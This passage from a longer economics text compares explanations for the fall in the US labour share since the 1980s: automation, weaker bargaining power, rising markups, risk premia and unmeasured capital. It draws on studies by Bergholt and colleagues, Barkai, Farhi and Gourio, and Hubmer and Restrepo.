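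Automation contributed increasingly to the fall in the labour share from the early 2000s, and market power became particularly important after 2009. Bergholt and colleagues still find that these two are the main causes when they use other measures of the labour share, exclude software and research from investment, or require the shocks to behave as they would if σ were above one.

### How much do the rules determine the result?

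Bergholt and colleagues define automation as a shock that lowers wages and hours while raising output. They don't restrict how the labour share responds, but it must fall, because it equals wages times hours divided by output. Weaker bargaining power lowers wages and raises hours, so it could move the labour share either way. This difference makes it easier for the method to attribute a large fall in the labour share to automation, as Bergholt and colleagues recognise.

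The data could have contained few surprises of this kind, so the result is not circular in the way that equation (16) is. But the estimated automation shocks explain little of the variation in output, wages or hours. They mainly affect the labour share, which makes it harder to check that they really represent automation.

In their online appendix, Bergholt and colleagues test the method on artificial data from their model, where they know the true cause of every change. The method identifies the main causes of changes in the labour share and, if anything, exaggerates the role of bargaining power. But bargaining power has no permanent effect on the labour share in that model, so the test can't show whether the method would detect a permanent effect in an economy like Jacobo's.

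The rules also limit the method to measuring automation that raises productivity modestly. If new machines make the economy much more productive, wages may be higher four years later. The method would then attribute the change to better technology for making capital goods, or to more competition if profits fell.

Other events could look like automation. When a company moves a call centre abroad, American output may rise while wages and hours fall, and the method would not distinguish this from replacing the staff with software. Bergholt and colleagues accept that globalisation could have such effects, but cite industry and firm studies that find only a small role for it in the US labour share. Their appendix shows that the automation shocks initially reduce routine employment much more than other employment, as we would expect, although offshoring also affects many routine jobs.

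The rule for bargaining power may fail where employers have few competitors for staff. If the minimum wage falls in such a market, fewer people may be willing to work, so hours and output fall along with wages. Bergholt and colleagues expect the method to misclassify this as a change in the technology for making capital goods. If profits rise, however, the pattern is the exact opposite of the one the table shows for more competition, and the method would attribute it to greater market power. In either case, the estimates would understate the role of bargaining power.

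### What happens to investment?

Bergholt and colleagues also add real investment per person to their data. This investment rises permanently when workers lose bargaining power, but automation doesn't seem to affect it. That appears to contradict Jacobo's finding that automation explains the growth of investment.

The result for bargaining power fits the paper's own model, in which output and investment eventually rise in the same proportion, so the investment share doesn't change.

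The result for automation is harder to explain. In the model, the income that workers lose to automation goes to capital in the long run. So if automation lowers the labour share by three percentage points, raising capital's share from 30% to 33%, the capital-output ratio and the steady-state investment share must both rise by 10%.

The individual shocks may be too small for such an effect to show up. A typical automation shock lowers the labour share by less than 1%, or less than 0.6 percentage points if workers initially receive 60% of output. The steady-state investment share would then rise by less than 2%, which is hard to detect because investment is so volatile. Alternatively, some of the shocks may be offshoring rather than automation, which would reduce demand for American labour without requiring more capital in the United States.

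The national figures raise the same difficulty, because business K/Y fell between 1982 and 2019 and the gross investment share had little trend. If automation caused at least half of the fall in the labour share over this period, something else must have lowered K/Y by more than automation raised it.

### Why do the results for bargaining power differ?

Bergholt and colleagues assume that a loss of bargaining power lowers wages and raises employment, while automation lowers both. Jacobo's models predict the same effects, so these rules don't explain the disagreement. If Jacobo's theory were correct, Bergholt and colleagues' method should still be able to tell the two apart.

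The choice of period partly explains the disagreement. Jacobo's best evidence for bargaining power is the reversal in profits and unemployment around 1980, and the main estimates of Bergholt and colleagues begin in 1983. But when Bergholt and colleagues extend the data back to 1948, automation is still the main cause of changes in the labour share, although market power is less important in the early decades.

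Another difference is that Bergholt and colleagues measure the contribution of surprises, while Jacobo compares whole periods. If union membership falls by the same amount every year, the fall soon stops being a surprise, but it can still make 2010 very different from 1980. Bergholt and colleagues could therefore miss part of its effect, but they report that the predictable part of their estimates doesn't explain much of the decline in the labour share.

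The most important difference between the approaches is what they count as bargaining power. In Jacobo's models, firms have no market power over their customers, so a large and lasting rise in the profit wedge M comes mainly from workers losing bargaining power. He leaves out market power partly because its effects are hard to distinguish from those of workers' weaker bargaining power, and partly because he regards a rising markup as the outcome to explain. Bergholt and colleagues include both and distinguish them mainly by output. They attribute a fall in wages to workers' weaker bargaining power if output and hours rise, and to firms' greater market power if output falls and profits rise.

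Some of what Jacobo calls a loss of bargaining power may therefore be what Bergholt and colleagues call market power. Both attribute the fall in the labour share to automation and a wider gap between prices and costs, but they disagree about what widened the gap. We can't tell which explanation is right from the capital-output ratio, because a rise in M has the same effect on it whether firms have gained power over their workers or over their customers.

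## Could markups, risk or unmeasured capital explain the same record?

Markups, risk and unmeasured capital can each explain part of the record, and the choice between them changes the estimate of automation. American statistics include the labour share and the capital-output ratio, but not the profit wedge M or the return that owners require, so economists have to estimate or assume those two. Depending on how they do it, the same data imply that machines now do many more tasks than in the 1980s, about as many, or far fewer.

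### Stronger firms or weaker workers?

Suppose weaker competition across the economy lets firms raise their prices further above their costs, so that M rises from 1.1 to 1.2. With σ at 0.6 and R at 15%, K/Y falls from 1.5 to 1.42 and the labour share falls from 68.4% to 62.0%.

In Jacobo's models, a loss of workers' bargaining power lowers K/Y by as much as a loss of competition among firms does, if both raise 1 + μ by the same percentage. We therefore can't tell from K/Y and the labour share alone which of the two occurred.

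But unlike a markup, μ includes the return that owners require, so a rise in that return can raise μ even if firms have gained no power over workers or customers.

### What should lower interest rates have done?

The case for rising markups starts with the fall in interest rates. *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends* (Farhi and Gourio, 2018) reports that the one-year US interest rate, after expected inflation, averaged 2.8% in 1984–2000 and −0.35% in 2001–16. If the return that owners require had fallen by as much, the paper's estimated user cost of capital would have dropped from 10.6% to 7.5%.

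This measure of the capital-output ratio covers all private capital, including housing. The ratio should have risen from 2.13 to about 3.03 if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is one, or to about 2.54 if σ is 0.5. It rose only to 2.28, and the investment share fell from 17.3% to 16.5%.

Firms may have limited investment because they had gained market power, which raises M. Or the return they require may not have fallen with safe interest rates, because investors saw more risk. K/Y may also have risen, but statisticians missed some of the capital.

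### Profit as what is left over

In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) attributes the shortfall to profit. He estimated what US nonfinancial corporations would pay each year if they rented all their capital. For each type of asset, he took the cost of funds, subtracted the expected rise in the asset's price, added depreciation and adjusted for taxes. He set the cost of equity at the ten-year Treasury yield plus five percentage points. He counted the output left after wages, capital costs and indirect taxes as pure profit.

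The table gives the start and end of his fitted trends. K/Y is capital's share divided by the user cost.

| | 1984 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of funds | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| User cost of capital | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Capital costs, share of output | 32% | 25% |
| Pure profit, share of output | −5.6% | 7.9% |
| K/Y | 1.69 | 1.88 |

The rise in pure profit was worth about $14,600 per employee in 2014. The labour share fell by 11% of its initial level, and capital's share fell by 22%. If machines had simply replaced workers, capital's share should have risen.

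The general formula can reproduce these figures without any automation. With σ at 0.6, the lower user cost raises K/Y by 23% and the wider profit wedge lowers it by about 8%. The predicted net rise is 14%, compared with an actual rise of 11%.

The main weakness is the starting year. A profit share of −5.6% in 1984, when interest rates were very high, means that corporations as a group failed to cover their costs. *70 Years of US Corporate Profits* (Barkai and Benzell, 2018) extends the calculation back to 1946 and finds that the profit share fell until the early 1980s before it rose. In 2015 it was still lower than in the decade after the Second World War.

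Their capital-output ratio has no trend over the seventy years, so capital's share of income mostly follows the estimated user cost. The profit share moves in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two shares. An error in the estimated user cost would produce the same pattern, because any capital cost it misses is counted as profit.

Other measures of profit also fall and then rise, but by very different amounts. Across the measures that Barkai and Benzell compare, the increase after 1984 ranges from 1.7 to 13.6 percentage points. They left out Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout's prominent markup estimates because these implied profits above 80% of output in 2014, when only 42% of output remained after wages.

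They also asked whether firms were earning a temporary return on capital that was costly to install. If so, high profits should have come with rapid investment. If anything, the ratio of investment to capital moved in the opposite direction from profits.

### Why didn't high profits attract more investment?

In a 2017 working paper, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argued that American firms had invested less since the early 2000s than their stock market values would suggest, partly because competition had declined.

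Market power can explain why a high Tobin's q doesn't lead to investment. Suppose a company's machines would cost $100 million to replace, but investors value the company at $250 million because no rival can enter its market. Its q, the ratio of market value to replacement cost, is 2.5. But selling more would lower its price, so another $10 million of machines may add only $10 million to the company's value, leaving no gain from buying them.

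In Farhi and Gourio's model, q rises from 2.5 to 3.8 between the two periods they compare, while investment falls from 8.1% to 7.2% of the capital stock.

But a higher markup doesn't explain the fall in investment relative to capital in the long run. It eventually reduces both in the same proportion, so their ratio returns to its old level. Farhi and Gourio attribute the fall to slower productivity growth and a slower decline in machine prices, with faster depreciation partly offsetting the two. Weak investment relative to capital is therefore evidence of rising markups only while firms are still adjusting to them.

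### Did investors become more worried about risk?

Barkai's method adds a constant risk premium to the interest rate. Farhi and Gourio instead use share prices to estimate the return that investors require. If dividends are 2% of a share's price and investors expect dividends to grow by 3% a year, their expected return is about 5%.

Share prices rose relative to dividends between the two periods, but less than such a large fall in interest rates would normally cause. The required return fell only from 5.9% to 4.9%, so its premium over the safe rate widened from 3.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Farhi and Gourio interpret the wider premium mainly as greater fear of a rare, severe recession.

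The markup needed to explain the remaining profit rises from 7.9% to 14.6%. With the safe interest rate as the cost of capital, which ignores risk, it rises from 16.5% to 33.0%.

They then calculate how much each change contributed to the two ratios.

| | Change in K/Y | Change in I/Y (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greater willingness to save | +0.29 | +2.2 |
| Slower fall in machine prices | +0.18 | −0.6 |
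| Slower productivity and population growth | +0.04 | −0.7 |
| Higher markups | −0.13 | −1.0 |
| Greater risk | −0.12 | −0.9 |
| Faster depreciation | −0.11 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.15 | −0.8 |

Markups and risk each lower K/Y by about 6%, and together they cancel most of the effect of greater saving. Automation is missing from the table because the estimated weight on capital hardly changes. Farhi and Gourio contrast their findings with those of Gauti Eggertsson, Jacob Robbins and Ella Getz Wold, who explain many of the same trends mainly through greater saving and market power.

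μ, as Jacobo defines it, rises from about 32% to 36% in these data. That increases 1 + μ by less than 4%, compared with a 6% rise in M. The increase is smaller because a lower required return offsets part of the extra profit. An economist who looked only at μ would therefore underestimate how much market power had grown.

The risk premium is hard to measure. Barkai cites several studies in which it was stable or falling after the 1980s, while all nine of Farhi and Gourio's own simple estimates show an increase. This disagreement affects the size of the change in profits more than its direction. In one of Barkai's tests, pure profit rises by 15 percentage points if the premium is constant and by 10 if the premium rises by three points.

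The effect of risk on K/Y also depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Farhi and Gourio assume that savers readily do so when the return is good, so more risk makes them hold less capital. If savers were much less willing, more risk would lead them to save more as a precaution and K/Y would rise, but the estimated markup would stay the same.

### How much capital could be missing?

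The national accounts still leave out most spending on staff training, brands and better ways of organising a company. If the capital this spending creates has grown quickly, K/Y has risen by more than the official figures show.

Farhi and Gourio consider a case in which statisticians missed 10% of investment in the first period and 30% in the second. Under these assumptions, true K/Y rose 31%, from 2.32 to 3.04, while measured K/Y rose 7%. The true investment share rose from 18.8% to 22.0% instead of falling. Investment would then have responded to cheap capital as expected, but the official statistics would have missed the response.

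This case, which they call largely illustrative, requires missing capital worth about a year's GDP. By their figures, software, research and other intellectual property in the accounts make up about 6% of measured capital, so the missing capital would be worth about seven times the recorded intellectual property. The markup still rises by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 6.7 without the missing capital.

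Unmeasured capital explains so little profit because counting it raises measured output as well as costs. Suppose a retailer has given its staff training worth $100 million, which loses 20% of its value each year. At a required return of 5%, this capital costs $25 million a year. If the stock grows by 3% a year, the retailer also produces $23 million of new training a year, which is missing from its accounts. Counting both the cost and the new training lowers the retailer's profit by only $2 million.

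In general, counting a dollar of unmeasured capital lowers estimated profit by the required return minus the growth rate, whatever the depreciation rate. That difference was about two percentage points in 2001–16. Unmeasured capital would have to be worth roughly six times GDP to eliminate the profit that Farhi and Gourio estimate for those years.

Barkai reached a similar conclusion by testing many hypothetical histories of missing capital. None removed the whole increase in profit. To remove half of it, corporations would have needed at least $22 trillion of unrecorded capital in 2014, over 50% more than their recorded capital. Adding existing estimates of training, marketing and organisational capital removed about one of the 13.5 points.

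### What does the unexplained income imply about automation?

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman coined the term "factorless income" in their 2019 paper *Accounting for Factorless Income* for the income that remains after subtracting wages and the estimated cost of capital. It may be profit, the return on capital that statisticians have missed, or the result of an error in the estimated user cost of capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman consider the last explanation the most promising. They are sceptical of the profit explanation because it implies that profits rise whenever interest rates fall.

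Four sets of estimates by Farhi and Gourio show how much the results depend on this choice. They assume σ is one, so their weight on capital corresponds to the task weight a. Each row compares one set's estimates for 1984–2000 and 2001–16, and all four sets fit the same official data.

| How they treat the unexplained income | M | Required return | True K/Y | Task weight a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
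| All profit, with no allowance for risk | 1.17 → 1.33 | 2.8% → −0.4% | 2.13 → 2.28 | 0.18 → 0.12 |
| Profit and risk | 1.08 → 1.15 | 5.9% → 4.9% | 2.13 → 2.28 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| Profit, risk and more missing capital | 1.07 → 1.11 | 5.9% → 4.9% | 2.32 → 3.04 | 0.26 → 0.32 |
| No profit, all of it a cost of capital | 1 → 1 | 9.3% → 10.4% | 2.13 → 2.28 | 0.30 → 0.34 |

In the first row, workers take over a third of machines' tasks, which Farhi and Gourio consider somewhat implausible. The weight does not change in the second row, and it rises by 19% in the third and 14% in the fourth. With σ at 0.6 and the productivity of capital unchanged, the general formula gives changes of −20%, +3%, +24% and +11% for the four rows. The size of the automation shock is therefore as uncertain as the size of profits.

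Farhi and Gourio also reject the fourth row, because it implies that owners recently required a return about ten percentage points above the safe interest rate. But Moll and colleagues expect automation to raise the return on capital, so part of what Barkai counts as profit could be that higher return.

The second row seems the most reasonable starting point, because it estimates the required return from share prices instead of assuming it. Missing capital has probably also increased somewhat, which would put the truth between the second and third rows. Automation would then have raised a by between zero and a fifth.

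### Could workers have lost their share of the profits?

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that a fall in workers' bargaining power explains the American record better than a rise in firms' market power. Both changes could raise profits and lower the labour share, but they should affect unemployment and inflation differently. A firm that gains power over its customers raises prices and produces less, so it needs fewer workers. When workers lose power, they accept lower pay at any given rate of unemployment, so firms can hire more people without inflation rising. Before the pandemic, the United States had both low unemployment and low inflation.

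Losing a union could raise a company's profit without changing its investment. Suppose a company earns $12 million a year above all its costs, and a strong union obtains $4 million of that in higher wages. If the union disappears, the company's reported profit rises from $8 million to $12 million. A new machine still earns what it did before, so the company has no reason to change how many it buys.

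In this example, when workers lose bargaining power, measured profits rise but K/Y does not change. Investment depends on the wedge between the price and what the firm would pay in wages if it had no profit to share. That wedge was always large, and the only change is that workers stopped receiving part of it. In Jacobo's account, by contrast, the wedge itself widens and K/Y falls. The example would also fit the Veneto evidence that workers shared in profits only after the firm had covered the full cost of its capital.

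The long-run data offer some support. If profits came only from market power over customers, a higher profit share should reduce the shares of both labour and capital. But Barkai and Benzell found that the correlation between the profit share and the labour share was only −19% over 1946–2015, compared with −83% over 1984–2015, when unions were weaker. They suggest that firms used to share profits with their employees, so the two shares could rise together.

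Low unemployment is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ageing workforce also reduces unemployment, since older workers change jobs less often. The share of adults with a job was lower in 2001–16 than in 1984–2000, which does not suggest that cheaper labour had led to a hiring boom, although ageing explains much of the fall too. Low inflation could likewise reflect cheap imports or central bank policy.

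Worker power and market power may also depend on each other. A union can't win a share of profits that competition has eliminated. If competition had declined but unions had not, workers might have received part of the extra profit, and the labour share would have fallen less.

### Large firms and automation

Industry data can help separate automation from markups, because the labour share fell very unevenly across industries. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) reports that it fell by 20 percentage points in manufacturing and 12 in retail between 1982 and 2012. Yet the labour share of the median manufacturing firm has risen since the 1980s, from 71% to 74%.

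A fall in the aggregate labour share without a fall at the typical firm seems to favour markups over automation as the explanation. If machines had become cheaper for everyone, the typical firm should have replaced workers too. But if customers had moved to large firms with high markups and low labour shares, the aggregate labour share could have fallen even if most firms' labour shares hadn't changed.

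Hubmer and Restrepo show that automation can produce the same pattern if automating each task has a fixed cost. Suppose software that manages a warehouse costs $5 million to develop and saves $1 per parcel. A retailer that ships 20 million parcels a year recovers the cost in three months, while one that ships 100,000 would need fifty years. The large retailer automates and takes customers from the small one, which still relies on workers.

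Survey data support the assumption. Within narrow industries, the largest 1% of firms are 1.7 times as likely to use robots, specialised software and similar technologies as firms just above the middle. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimate how much a firm's output rises when the firm uses 1% more capital. For the largest manufacturers, the figure rose from 0.11% in the 1960s and 1970s to 0.31% after 2000, and for large firms in other sectors it rose from 0.09% to 0.17%.

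They then fit a model to each sector in which capital becomes cheaper, especially for tasks that workers used to perform, and customers become easier to reach, which lets productive firms with high markups expand. In manufacturing, cheaper capital explains most of the fall in the labour share and almost all of the increase in large firms' share of sales. In retail, the shift towards high-markup firms explains 90% of the increase in concentration but only about 20% of the fall in the labour share, or 2.4 of the 12 percentage points.

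These results weaken one of Barkai's arguments. Barkai found that the labour share fell most in industries where sales became more concentrated in a few firms, and took this as evidence of declining competition. His comparison has the advantage of not depending on an estimate of the user cost. But if large firms automate first, automation raises concentration and lowers the labour share even if competition is as strong as before.

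Automation can also be mistaken for a markup. A common method compares how much labour contributes to a firm's output with how much of the firm's revenue goes to wages. If 1% more labour raises output by 0.7% and wages are 60% of revenue, the ratio of price to marginal cost is 0.7/0.6, a markup of about 17%. But if the firm has automated and 1% more labour adds only 0.6%, the true markup is zero. An economist who assumes that the firm uses the same technology as its smaller rivals would still use 0.7% and report a markup of 17%.

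When Hubmer and Restrepo allow technology to differ between large and small firms, they find no increase in the overall manufacturing markup. In an earlier version of their paper (2021), they cite a study of US factories by Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle that reached the same conclusion. Outside manufacturing, the shift towards high-markup firms lowered the labour share by 6%.

The division between cheaper capital and easier access to customers is valid only if nothing else changed. It leaves out bargaining power, so any effect of weaker unions would be attributed to one or both of those forces. This is a particular concern in manufacturing, where unions used to be strong.

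Their results also suggest why so much automation might barely change K/Y. In the estimates they use, capital prices fell by about two-thirds over the thirty years. With σ at 0.6, such a fall would lower K/Y in current prices by 35% if firms automated no new tasks. The task weight a would have to rise by about 54% to keep K/Y constant.
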